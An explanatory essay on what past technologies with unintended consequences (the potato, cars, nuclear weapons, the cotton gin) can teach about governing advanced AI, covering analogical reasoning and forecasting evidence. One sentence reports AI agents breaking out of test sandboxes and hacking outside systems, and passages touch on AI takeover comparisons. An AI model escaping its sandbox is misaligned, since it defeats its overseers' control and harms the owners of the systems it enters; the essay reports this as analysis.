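# What past technologies with unintended consequences can teach about managing advanced AI

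## Why people compare AI with earlier technologies

People arguing about how to manage artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on the history of other technologies. They cite steam engines, motor cars, nuclear weapons and the internet, and, less often, crops and colonies. Many of these had effects that nobody who made or adopted them intended, and sometimes those were their largest effects.

The potato is a simple first example of a technology with unintended consequences. Spanish ships brought it from the Andes to Europe in the sixteenth century. Over the following centuries it became a staple of the poor across much of northern Europe, and economic historians credit it with part of the continent's population growth. In Ireland, a large share of the people came to live on little else. When blight destroyed the crop in the 1840s, about a million of them died, and mass emigration changed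 the politics of Ireland, Britain and the United States. Can we learn anything from this history about managing AI?

People who worry about AI recognize some of what happened with the tuber. Many households separately adopted something useful for sensible reasons, and the combined effect of their choices became visible only generations later. But a tuber has no developers, goals or software updates, and people disagree about whether such a resemblance is useful.

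Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people across much intellectual work, including systems more capable than any yet built. It is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses in much the same loose sense. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Steam engines and potatoes raise no such problem, which is one reason to be careful about using them as precedents. A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, is one that people use across most of the economy and that leads to further inventions. Many economists consider AI a general-purpose technology.

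As of late November 2026, AI systems are strong on technical work that a computer can check and weaker where success is a matter of judgment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises an earlier METR report, which estimated that the developer Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible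 range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply.

### Reassurance, alarm and doubt about precedent

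Some people find history reassuring because earlier technologies that people feared turned out well. The investor Marc Andreessen is probably the best-known person to hold this view, and Schlott (2026) makes the same argument in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* lists past fears that did not come true. Newspapers in the 1940s warned that the first electronic computers might become "the monster in control". In 1986 the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler described a "grey goo" scenario in which self-replicating machines consume the biosphere, and by 2004 he wished he had never coined the term. An English professor coined "Frankenfood" in a letter to a newspaper in 1992, and a decade of alarm about genetically modified crops followed. The column also cites the social scientist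 George Gaskell, who found that the volume of media coverage predicted public fear, but the underlying risk did not.

Nobody has built Drexler's machines, though, so the survival of the biosphere is no evidence about what happens when people do build something dangerous. Computers and genetically modified crops are better evidence because people have used both for decades. The column concedes that the loudest warnings about AI now come from the people who make it, and calls this a new development.

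The optimistic comparison also assumes that people will control AI. a16z, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded, describes AI as a computer program that people own and control "like any other technology". If that is right, the many technologies that stayed under human control are a fair sample to reason from. But in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Garton Ash (2026) reports that within a few months AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken out of their sandboxes (closed test environments) and hacked into outside systems. Those incidents make it hard to take control for granted in the comparison, though they don't show that developers will lose control of advanced AI.

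A second group finds the same history alarming, because past technologies did great harm that nobody planned. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues this directly. Its title plays on "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and it accepts for the sake of argument that AI resembles the farming and industrial revolutions. Even then, it argues, a calculation of long-run net benefit leaves out the transition, when the harm can last for generations. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) makes a similar point about the motor car, which killed more than 7,000 people in Britain in 1934 alone.

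These two groups can agree about the facts, since a technology can leave its first users worse off and their great-grandchildren much richer. Much of the disagreement is about which people to count and over how many years.

The third group thinks AI is too different for either record to be a useful guide. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, warns that analogies console people and hide how new the situation is. Mint's *The end of history as a guide?* gives a more technical reason: autonomous systems have begun to rewrite their own code, and an economy that contains them may not follow the old patterns. People who hold this view don't always acknowledge that if precedent counts for nothing, past disasters aren't grounds for alarm either, and the case for caution has to rest entirely on what people can learn about AI itself.

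### How the comparisons entered the debate

Fisher and Severini trace the oldest comparisons, which came from industry, to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the mid-20th century, the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly spoke of an approaching "singularity", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

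Computing then replaced coal as the model. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, declared the singularity inevitable in 1983, and in 1993 he gave three mechanisms for it: steady acceleration, machines that improve on their own intelligence, and competition among people to get there first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil generalised from the microchip. He argued that technology as a whole grows exponentially, because each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, and the next takes over on a steeper curve. He put the singularity in the mid-2040s.

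The forecaster Theodore Modis replied that the whole series is itself an S-curve and that humanity is somewhere near the middle of it. Data alone have trouble settling this. The usual S-curve has the formula $L/(1+e^{-k(t-t_0)})$, where $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ the growth rate and $t_0$ the midpoint, and well before the midpoint it is almost identical to the plain exponential $Le^{k(t-t_0)}$. Someone who stands on the early part of the curve can't see the ceiling. Nor do people who fit S-curves always find it: in 2005 Modis expected internet use to settle at about 72 per cent, and Fisher and Severini give the American figure as around 92 per cent and still rising. (Modis did say that his number was only notional.)

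The belief that AI will break with the past began as an extrapolation from past growth, first in coal and then in computer chips. People who say that precedent no longer applies are therefore often relying on precedent themselves, and any general doubt about historical comparison applies to their extrapolation too.

Economists introduced comparisons with general-purpose technologies and considered shorter periods. Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. There is also some economic evidence against acceleration. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study that found research productivity was halving about every 13 years.

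The nuclear comparison entered international politics in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded that AI's own developers were ranking the threat with nuclear war. In August 2026 Garton Ash called Hiroshima "the most obvious historical analogy". The newsletter Changing Lanes calls the parallel so obvious that it is boring, and discusses industrial chemistry instead. A better objection might be that the bomb is a rather poor precedent for unintended consequences, because it did what its makers built it to do. It is still a precedent for catastrophe and for rivalry between states.

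Comparisons with farming and ecology are less common. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI at length with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and earlier computing. The Columbian Exchange, the movement of plants, animals, people and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, appears only in one row of a table of large historical shifts, where it is described as a massive demographic change that states and markets nonetheless absorbed. This description poorly fits the experience of the American societies that the epidemics destroyed, because the states that absorbed the change were mostly not their own.

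In industrial and agricultural comparisons, people adopt the new thing, for better or worse, while in ecological ones they are the weaker species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl as their servant. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* likens humanity's position beside a far more capable AI to that of Aboriginal Australians under British colonisation. The historian Niall Ferguson, quoted at length in Tooze's *Chartbook 451 What times are these?*, considers whether people are now in the position of horses, whose number in Britain fell from 3.3 million in 1911 to about 21,000 in 1965.

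These comparisons are vivid, but it is easy to pick whichever one suits your view. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* accepts that the owl may be the right comparison but points out that species also live in mutualism, where each benefits from the other, so the question is how likely each relationship is. Neither the owl fable nor the comparison with horses can answer that.

### Why the choice of comparison matters

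Someone who picks a precedent has usually gone some way towards picking a policy. Makrehchi is unusually explicit about this, and pairs each comparison with its own measures. (A safety case, in the first row, is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.)

| Comparison | What AI is supposed to share with it | Measures Makrehchi attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Irreversible, worldwide harm; civilian and military uses | Safety cases, outside audits, incident reporting, tracking of computing power, export controls |
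| Industrial Revolution | Higher productivity, displaced workers, concentrated ownership | Retraining, wage insurance, competition policy, open standards, computing power as public infrastructure |
| Personal computers, the internet, mobile phones | Cheap access for users, a few dominant producers, less privacy | Familiar tools such as standards, audits and liability |

Makrehchi regards the comparisons as complementary, and up to a point they are, since a government can pay for retraining and demand audits at the same time. But they conflict on computing power, because the industrial comparison supports spreading it widely, while the nuclear one supports monitoring and restricting who gets it. The paper pairs no policy with the Columbian Exchange. Taking that comparison seriously would probably mean focusing most on the moment of release, since nobody could have recalled the potato or smallpox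 once it had spread.

People can use the same episode to support opposite policies. Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with Britain's "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle, and which people now remember as a foolish restriction on cars. Crooked Timber gives a fuller account. The laws dealt with steam traction engines that might frighten horses, and Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz had built his first petrol car. Speed limits replaced the old laws in 1896, but drivers largely ignored the limits, and Britain abolished them in 1931. About 70 per cent of the people killed by cars in 1934 were walking or cycling, at a time when barely a tenth of households owned a car. In 1935 the government set a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas and this time enforced it, and road deaths fell by more than 10 per cent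 in the first year.

Andreessen's version ends in 1896 and supports leaving developers alone, while Crooked Timber's continues to the present, through safer cars, better roads and better medicine, and supports regulation. Both sides could use one episode from the longer version, in which Britain abolished its speed limits, saw the result, and brought a limit back four years later, when the cars were already on the road. People who are alarmed about AI doubt that they will get the kind of second chance that more relaxed people expect.

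## When a comparison with the past supports a conclusion

The usual story of the red flag laws stops too early, so a fuller history settled part of the argument about them. But history can't settle the rest, because inferring what will happen with AI from what happened to cars in Britain requires an argument by analogy. Philosophers have studied such arguments since Aristotle, and they have had more success explaining how these arguments fail than writing rules for good ones.

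### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy starts from a source case, the past episode that someone reasons from, and ends with a claim about a target case, the present or future one they want to know about. It has this form:

1. The source case had features F and outcome O.
2. The target case has features like F.
3. So the target case will probably have an outcome like O.

The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable rule, or even a plausible candidate, for valid inferences by analogy.

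Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences justifies far too many conclusions, though John Stuart Mill held a similar view of how to judge a comparison. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as", for swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", for line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but this similarity gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do the same.

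A shared feature supports the conclusion only if it makes the outcome more likely than it is in general, that is, if $P(O \mid F) > P(O)$. A similarity can even count against the conclusion, as the cold does when microbes in Antarctica's frozen lakes are used to argue that simple life may exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica but a better place for life.

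In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy as a table with one column for each case. The rows show how similar the cases are, and each column shows the causes and effects within one case. The features fall into three groups, whose names the encyclopedia credits to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of known features of the source case that people can't yet confirm or rule out for the target.

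Cars and AI can both harm people who never bought them, as cars harmed pedestrians and cyclists in 1934. This similarity is part of the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes the difference that people can copy AI in seconds and send it abroad, which they can't do with a car. Britain imposed an effective speed limit when cars were already on the road, but nobody knows whether a late limit would work for AI, so that belongs to the neutral analogy. Any conclusion people hope to draw comes from this neutral part. A disanalogy is a difference that affects whether the conclusion carries over. Ease of copying looks like one here, because the police can enforce a speed limit only on cars they can find.

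Hesse also required that the shared features be causally connected to the outcome, and that no essential difference had come to light. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, for instance, until they found that heat is not conserved. Her causal requirement is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, but it was a good guess. (He also asked for an experiment, which people who reason from history to AI can rarely have.)

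Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps the better part of Hesse's. He requires a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the outcome, and some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. You identify the features the connection depends on and check whether the target has them. Suppose you know that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and you suspect that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. You test this by finding the assumptions used in the proof about rectangles and checking whether they hold in three dimensions, since listing the ways boxes resemble rectangles doesn't help.

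In history, a causal explanation plays the role of the proof, and historians often disagree about these explanations. A conclusion drawn from a comparison with the past can't be more certain than the explanation of what happened.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general scheme can determine when an analogy supports a conclusion. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) describes his view that each inference gets its force from some local fact. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that it had mountains, because light and shadow work the same way there as on earth. Norton's view is persuasive when the common fact is obvious. With AI, people mostly disagree about whether there is a common fact at all, so they still need some procedure for arguing about it.

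The two cases don't need to look alike. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are similar. A potato and a language model have almost nothing in common, but a population could come to depend on a single variety of either.

### Four uses of a past case

People cite a past case to show that something is possible, to estimate how likely it is, to suggest a mechanism to look for, or to find an institution to copy. Each use needs different evidence, and people often cite a case for one use when it only supports another.

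One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, as long as nothing about the new case rules it out. The Irish famine, for example, shows that sensible choices by many separate households can leave a whole country exposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this modest conclusion, that an idea deserves investigation, from claims about how probable it is, and says that translating between the two is difficult.

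To estimate how likely an event is, people need many comparable cases, including ones in which it did not happen. US officials used only one when they approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports that they decided the Welsh port of Milford Haven was the most comparable site and looked no further. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

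Milford Haven did show that such a port could run for some years without a disaster, but it was poor evidence about how likely a disaster was. If the chance of one is $p$ each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$. A port with a 5 per cent annual risk therefore has about a 60 per cent chance of a clean first decade. (One spill doesn't establish the true risk either.)

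A better sample can greatly change an estimate, though the evidence here is only an anecdote. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli schools, and its members expected to need between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member about similar projects. The man recalled that about 40 per cent of such teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he made his first estimate but hadn't used it. The project took eight years.

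Overall similarity hardly matters when a comparison is used to suggest a mechanism. People need a good causal account of the past case and some way to observe the present one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model that combines features of the nuclear arms race and patent races. In this model, investment in safety can increase total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. People can check whether AI developers behave this way without believing that AI is like a nuclear weapon.

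Borrowing an institution is more demanding, because someone has to know why it worked and then find the same conditions in the new case. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI, and many of them discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Most stress the limits of copying the IAEA. Inspectors can track nuclear material more easily than software that changes quickly, private firms play a much larger part in AI, and states don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Some researchers therefore propose controlling advanced chips the way governments control the material for bombs. Chips would still be harder to control than nuclear material, because they aren't radioactive and are harder to detect, and a developer can release a trained model without handing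 over any chips.

Hatz argues that critics who list such differences overlook other benefits of the comparison: a vocabulary for talking about strategy, warnings about what won't work, and precedents for ambitious proposals. This seems fair, though the precedents offer less support than they appear to. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. This shows that a leading power can make such an offer, but one failed case gives little reason to expect that rivals would accept.

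### The transfer test

Bartha's requirements, together with a question about policy, make a practical tool, the transfer test. It consists of four questions to put to any past case that someone applies to AI:

1. What mechanism produced the outcome?
2. What conditions did the mechanism need?
3. Does AI meet those conditions?
4. What action follows?

How good the answers have to be depends on how the comparison is used. A rough answer about the conditions is enough to show that something is possible, but copying an institution requires a detailed one. The question about action matters because a comparison can be sound without supporting any particular policy.

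In *AI is (not) the new*, a paper from Google Research, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) object to claims such as "AI is the new electricity" because the people who make them rarely specify which property of electricity they mean. They ask instead for three details: the activity that a technology changes (the "epistemic site"), the principle by which the technology organises that activity (the "governing logic"), and the technical mechanism that puts the principle into practice. They then separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices.

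The telegraph's effects differed by activity, so a comparison with it needs to specify which activity it concerns. In news reporting, the telegraph cut the time between an event and the report of it, and encouraged factual dispatches stripped of context. In commodity markets, it reorganised trading and gave rise to modern financial speculation. "AI is the new telegraph" could be a claim about journalism or about finance, and the transfer test is useful only after someone has specified which.

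Printing had both structural and contingent consequences. The press itself ended the gradual drift of hand-copied texts, because it could produce thousands of identical copies. The division of the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also depended on translations into everyday languages and political protection from local princes.

The table below applies the transfer test to printing and to the two examples that Qadri and colleagues discuss at greatest length, indexes and encyclopedias. The actions for those two come from their account, and the actions for printing are inferences from it.

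| Past case | Mechanism | Conditions it needed | Does generative AI meet them? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and stable texts | Mechanical copying made every copy the same | A fixed text to copy | Mostly not, since the same question can produce different answers | Don't count on AI to stabilise texts as print did |
| Printing and the division of the Church | Printed texts carried dissent widely | Translations, and princes who offered protection | Unknown, since it depends on institutions | Study the institutions as well as the technology |
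| Book indexes and library catalogues | A pointer leads the reader to a source | Separate sources, each with an address | Only partly, since a model blends its sources before it answers | Keep searchable sources alongside generated answers |
| Encyclopedias | Readers can challenge an editor or contributor | An identifiable person who made the judgement | No, since nobody signs what a model produces | Keep auditable sources where errors are costly |

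The comparisons with the index and the encyclopedia fail in a useful way. A language model predicts text from statistical patterns across everything it learned from, so it loses the boundaries between sources before it produces an answer. Qadri and colleagues argue that adding citations afterwards doesn't repair this, even in systems that first retrieve documents and then write an answer from them, though they accept that retrieval makes the loss partial. If the loss can be partial, it matters less that it comes from how the model works, because a reader who can open the retrieved document and find the relevant sentence has much of what a catalogue offered.

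They also accept that people can dispute where to draw the line. The opacity of these models might follow from the mathematics, or from developers' decisions to invest little in understanding the models and to keep the training data private. The difference matters for policy because a disclosure rule could reduce the second kind of opacity but would do little about the first. The paper is purely an argument, and Qadri and colleagues haven't tested whether using the framework leads people to better conclusions.

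### How people reason from the past

Most people who draw on the past don't work through a list of questions, and irrelevant resemblances can sway them. In *Seeing the past in the present*, the psychologist Gilovich (1981) asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. Some descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional who played in the same position, and those players got higher ratings. In another study, 42 political science students recommended a response to an invented international crisis, and irrelevant similarities to historical events influenced their recommendations. The samples were small and the students weren't statesmen, but the coaches judge players for a living.

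Presidents also use precedents. George H. W. Bush used one as a reason to fight the Gulf War and another in thinking about how to finish it. The historian Inboden quotes a letter that Bush wrote to his children on the last day of 1990, shortly before the war, asking how many lives might have been saved if force had been used earlier in the 1930s. Eight weeks later, when Iraqi units seemed to be withdrawing, Bush wrote in his diary that he didn't want "another draw, another Vietnam".

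American officials had themselves compared Vietnam with earlier crises. A Rockefeller Foundation essay on metaphors for AI recalls the 1965 debate in Lyndon Johnson's administration under the heading "More like Munich or more like Korea?" Green and Armstrong summarise Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) as concluding that most decisions made early in the war rested on forecasts that officials had drawn from analogies. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May described how American officials chose unsuitable precedents, analysed them badly, and so misjudged what foreign leaders would do. They recommended a structured procedure as a remedy.

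Such studies have to account for the fact that politicians also invoke historical lessons to sell policies they are committed to for other reasons, as E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* points out. A speech about Munich is therefore weak evidence that Munich persuaded the speaker. Bush's diary is better evidence, though people justify themselves in private too. A collection of bad decisions, such as Neustadt and May's, can show how analogies mislead people but not how often.

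Green and Armstrong tested whether a procedure for comparing similar cases improves forecasts. They e-mailed specialists descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes. Some specialists chose one. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, wrote down similarities and differences, scored each case for similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the highest-scoring case as the forecast, even if the specialist expected a different one.

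| Basis of the forecast | Average share correct | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28% | – |
| Unaided judgement | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all | 46% | 97 |
| One analogy only | 38% | 53 |
| Two or more analogies | 56% | 44 |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

The procedure did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. If it made no real difference, a gain at least this large would turn up about 4 per cent of the time. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), the later journal version, reports the same main figures. The specialists also did worse when they overruled the cases they had listed. They did this in 22 forecasts and were right in 25 per cent of them, while the mechanical rule was right in 45 per cent.

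Green and Armstrong used only eight conflicts and didn't assign people to the two methods at random. Someone who fills in the longer form and can think of several similar cases may know more to begin with, although years of experience in managing conflicts didn't improve the forecasts, which counts a little against this explanation. Simulations in which people played the parties were also more accurate than comparisons with the past. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, the simulations were right 62 per cent of the time and structured analogies 45 per cent.

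There is another reason for caution about AI. The specialists' forecasts were right 49 per cent of the time when based on cases that they or people close to them had lived through, and 37 per cent of the time when based on cases they knew from other people's accounts. That gap could be chance, since a difference that large would turn up about 7 per cent of the time without any real effect. But people today know the potato famine and the first steam engines only from other people's accounts, and nobody has lived through the arrival of advanced AI.

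### Metaphors in AI policy

*AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's review of AI metaphors for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies and sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what effects it has. The analogies include brains, aliens, stochastic parrots, electricity, nuclear weapons and pollution. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) places the review among several later attempts to collect and sort AI metaphors, including one based on conversations with language models.

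Maas traces how metaphors influence every stage of policymaking, from what engineers build to how judges rule. In copyright lawsuits, artists have called image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Others prefer the comparison to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which would make training lawful. American chatbot makers have an interest in having their products compared to search engines, because a 1996 law protects online services from liability for what their users post but may not cover text that a model composes.

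It is less clear how much a metaphor changes people's minds. In a 2011 study that Maas describes, most people preferred law-and-order policies whether they had read about crime as a "beast" or as a "virus". The virus metaphor made that majority smaller, and people who read it put more emphasis on policies modelled on public health.

A metaphor can be wrong when someone uses it to predict what will happen, so the transfer test applies to it. Maas holds that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose, but that may be true only when it is just a way of speaking. In one example from the Institute for Law & AI review, people have cited the disclosure of software flaws in favour of publishing AI research that others might misuse. Disclosure has usually helped defenders because the software's maker can then issue a patch, which requires a weakness that someone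 can fix quickly and cheaply. Software bugs often meet that condition, but people's readiness to trust a convincing voice on the telephone does not, so the precedent is a much better argument for publishing a way to find bugs than for publishing a way to imitate voices.

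## What makes a consequence unintended

The transfer test begins with the mechanism that produced an outcome, and calling the outcome "unintended" doesn't identify that mechanism. People use the word both for harm that critics warned about and for harm that no one at the time could have predicted, and it makes little sense to respond to both in the same way.

### Four words that people mix up

An unintended consequence is an effect that the people who made or adopted a technology were not aiming for, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Lead pollution from cars in cities was unintended, even though critics of leaded petrol warned about it in the 1920s.

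An unforeseen effect is one that nobody predicted. The Haber-Bosch process of 1912 takes nitrogen from the air to make fertiliser, and much of the world now depends on it for food. Nobody suspected until much later that the nitrogen would feed huge blooms of algae and leave "dead zones" in coastal waters, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr recounts in Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*. A chemist in 1912 could perhaps have guessed some of this, since people already knew that fertiliser dissolves in water and makes plants grow.

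An effect is unforeseeable if nobody could have predicted it with the knowledge of the time. The ozone damage caused by chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in spray cans, is probably an example, because when companies began selling them, nobody had worked out how chlorine destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. Mokyr expects such surprises because many inventions have a narrow "epistemic base", meaning they work before anyone understands why. People who can't explain why something works will struggle to predict what else it will do. Large language models are a fairly good example of such an invention.

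Whether an effect is unwanted depends on whom you ask. The spread of cotton across the American South after the 1790s enriched planters and mill owners but was a catastrophe for the people the planters enslaved.

### Merton's five sources

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why people fail to anticipate the results of what they do. Sociologists almost unanimously credit his paper with starting their debate on the subject, according to Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*. Merton gave five sources:

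1. Ignorance: people lack the relevant knowledge, or too many things interact for anyone to predict the result.
2. Error: people misjudge something they could have got right, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
3. The "imperious immediacy of interest": people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider any other.
4. Basic values: people do what they believe they must, whatever follows from it.
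5. Public predictions: people hear a forecast, change their behaviour, and so make the forecast wrong.

(Mica lists complexity separately from ignorance, which makes six.)

Better foresight could remove much of the error. Someone who picks a bad precedent and trusts it is making the mistake Merton described, and the transfer test is a way to catch it. Research can also reduce ignorance, though usually late and never completely.

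Foresight does much less to prevent unintended consequences that come from interests and values. A company that profits from a product may not want to know what else it does, and a more accurate forecast won't change that unless the company's incentives also change. Public predictions can themselves cause unintended consequences by changing how people act. The effect is sometimes good, since a warning can prevent the harm it describes. Such a warning will then look foolish, so a list of past fears that never came true may include harms that people averted by acting on the warnings.

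Mokyr puts AI in the category of ignorance. Climate scientists can estimate a range of outcomes for global warming and their probabilities, but he thinks nobody has the science to do this for AI. He also finds it hard to see how AI could threaten humanity's existence as nuclear weapons do. But if nobody can estimate AI's effects, one historian's difficulty imagining a catastrophe is weak evidence that there won't be one.

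### Accident, misuse and structure

For years, people who work on AI risk mostly sorted harms into two categories, accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways its makers didn't intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from people who use a system unethically, most clearly when they mean to hurt someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these categories leave out a great deal, and they added a third, structural risk. This is harm that arises because a technology changes incentives or the balance of power, without an accident or a malicious user.

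One historical illustration of structural harm is the European railway system in 1914. According to one prominent account, interlocking timetables meant governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped start and widen a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions. The trains ran as their designers intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the case is better at showing what structural harm would look like than at proving that it happened.

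You can tell the categories apart by imagining that one person had behaved better. If a bomber stays at home or an engineer is more careful, a particular harm becomes much less likely. A structural risk stays about the same, because the next person faces the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

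Dynamite is a good contrast because much of the harm it did came from misuse. Nitroglycerin was so unstable that it killed Alfred Nobel's brother Emil in 1864. Nobel found that he could stabilise it by mixing it with a powdery rock made of fossil algae, and in 1867 he patented the mixture for demolition and tunnelling. Changing Lanes describes how, within a few years, people were using it for assassinations and bombings, which continued until the First World War. Each bomber chose to kill, so the obvious remedies were to catch bombers and keep dynamite away from them.

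The military use of dynamite fits the category less well. The Prussian army used it against French fortifications in 1870, which isn't misuse in the way that a terrorist's bomb is. Nobel had also thought about war. He believed that armies able to destroy each other in an instant would keep the peace, so his mistake was about how people would respond. Restricting access had a cost too. France required a licence to make explosives, and nobody had finished arranging one when the war broke out, so the French couldn't reply in kind. (That detail comes from a newsletter and not from a military historian, so it can't support much of an argument against licensing AI.)

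Real cases often belong in more than one category. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators had initially blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. At the time, a new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the whole unit. The death was an accident, but the pressure on the engineers also contributed to it, and a more patient engineer would have faced the same pressure.

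### What the cotton gin did

A gin separates cotton fibre from its seeds. People in India and China had used gins with two rollers for centuries. These worked well on long-staple cotton, which has smooth seeds. In the United States, long-staple cotton grew only near the coast. Short-staple cotton could grow across much more of the South, but its fuzzy seeds cling to the fibre. In 1793, while staying on a plantation in Georgia, Eli Whitney built a gin that used wire teeth on a turning cylinder to drag the fibre through slits too narrow for the seeds. A rotating brush swept the clean fibre off the teeth.

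Estimates of how much labour the cotton gin saved vary a lot, but even the lowest, tenfold, is a very large saving. In *Cotton gin petition*, Whitney told Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, that two people using horses or water power could clean as much cotton as a hundred using existing gins. In *Correspondence of Eli Whitney*, he claimed only a tenfold gain for a machine that one man turned by hand. The Digital Public Library of America's *Cotton Gin and the Expansion of Slavery* estimates that cleaning a pound by hand took about ten hours, and that two people with a gin could clean about 50 pounds in the same time, a 25-fold gain per worker. The Freedom Center's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* gives five pounds a day by hand and 50 with the gin.

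US cotton output grew from fewer than 9,000 bales in 1790 to more than 200,000 in 1800 and more than 4 million in 1860, at 500 pounds to the bale, according to the Eli Whitney Museum and Workshop's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies*. The number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860, around 2.5 million of whom lived in the cotton-growing regions. Planters also wanted land, and in the 1830s the government expelled the Cherokee, the Choctaw and other nations from the Southeast, in large part to open it to cotton. It forced at least 60,000 people west, and more than 8,000 of them died on the way.

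The growth in the enslaved population, though often cited, is a poor measure of the cotton gin's effect. The total population of the United States grew faster over the same period, about eightfold. Congress also banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, so most of the later increase came from births. Cotton probably had more effect on where planters forced enslaved people to live, what work they made them do, and how profitable slavery remained.

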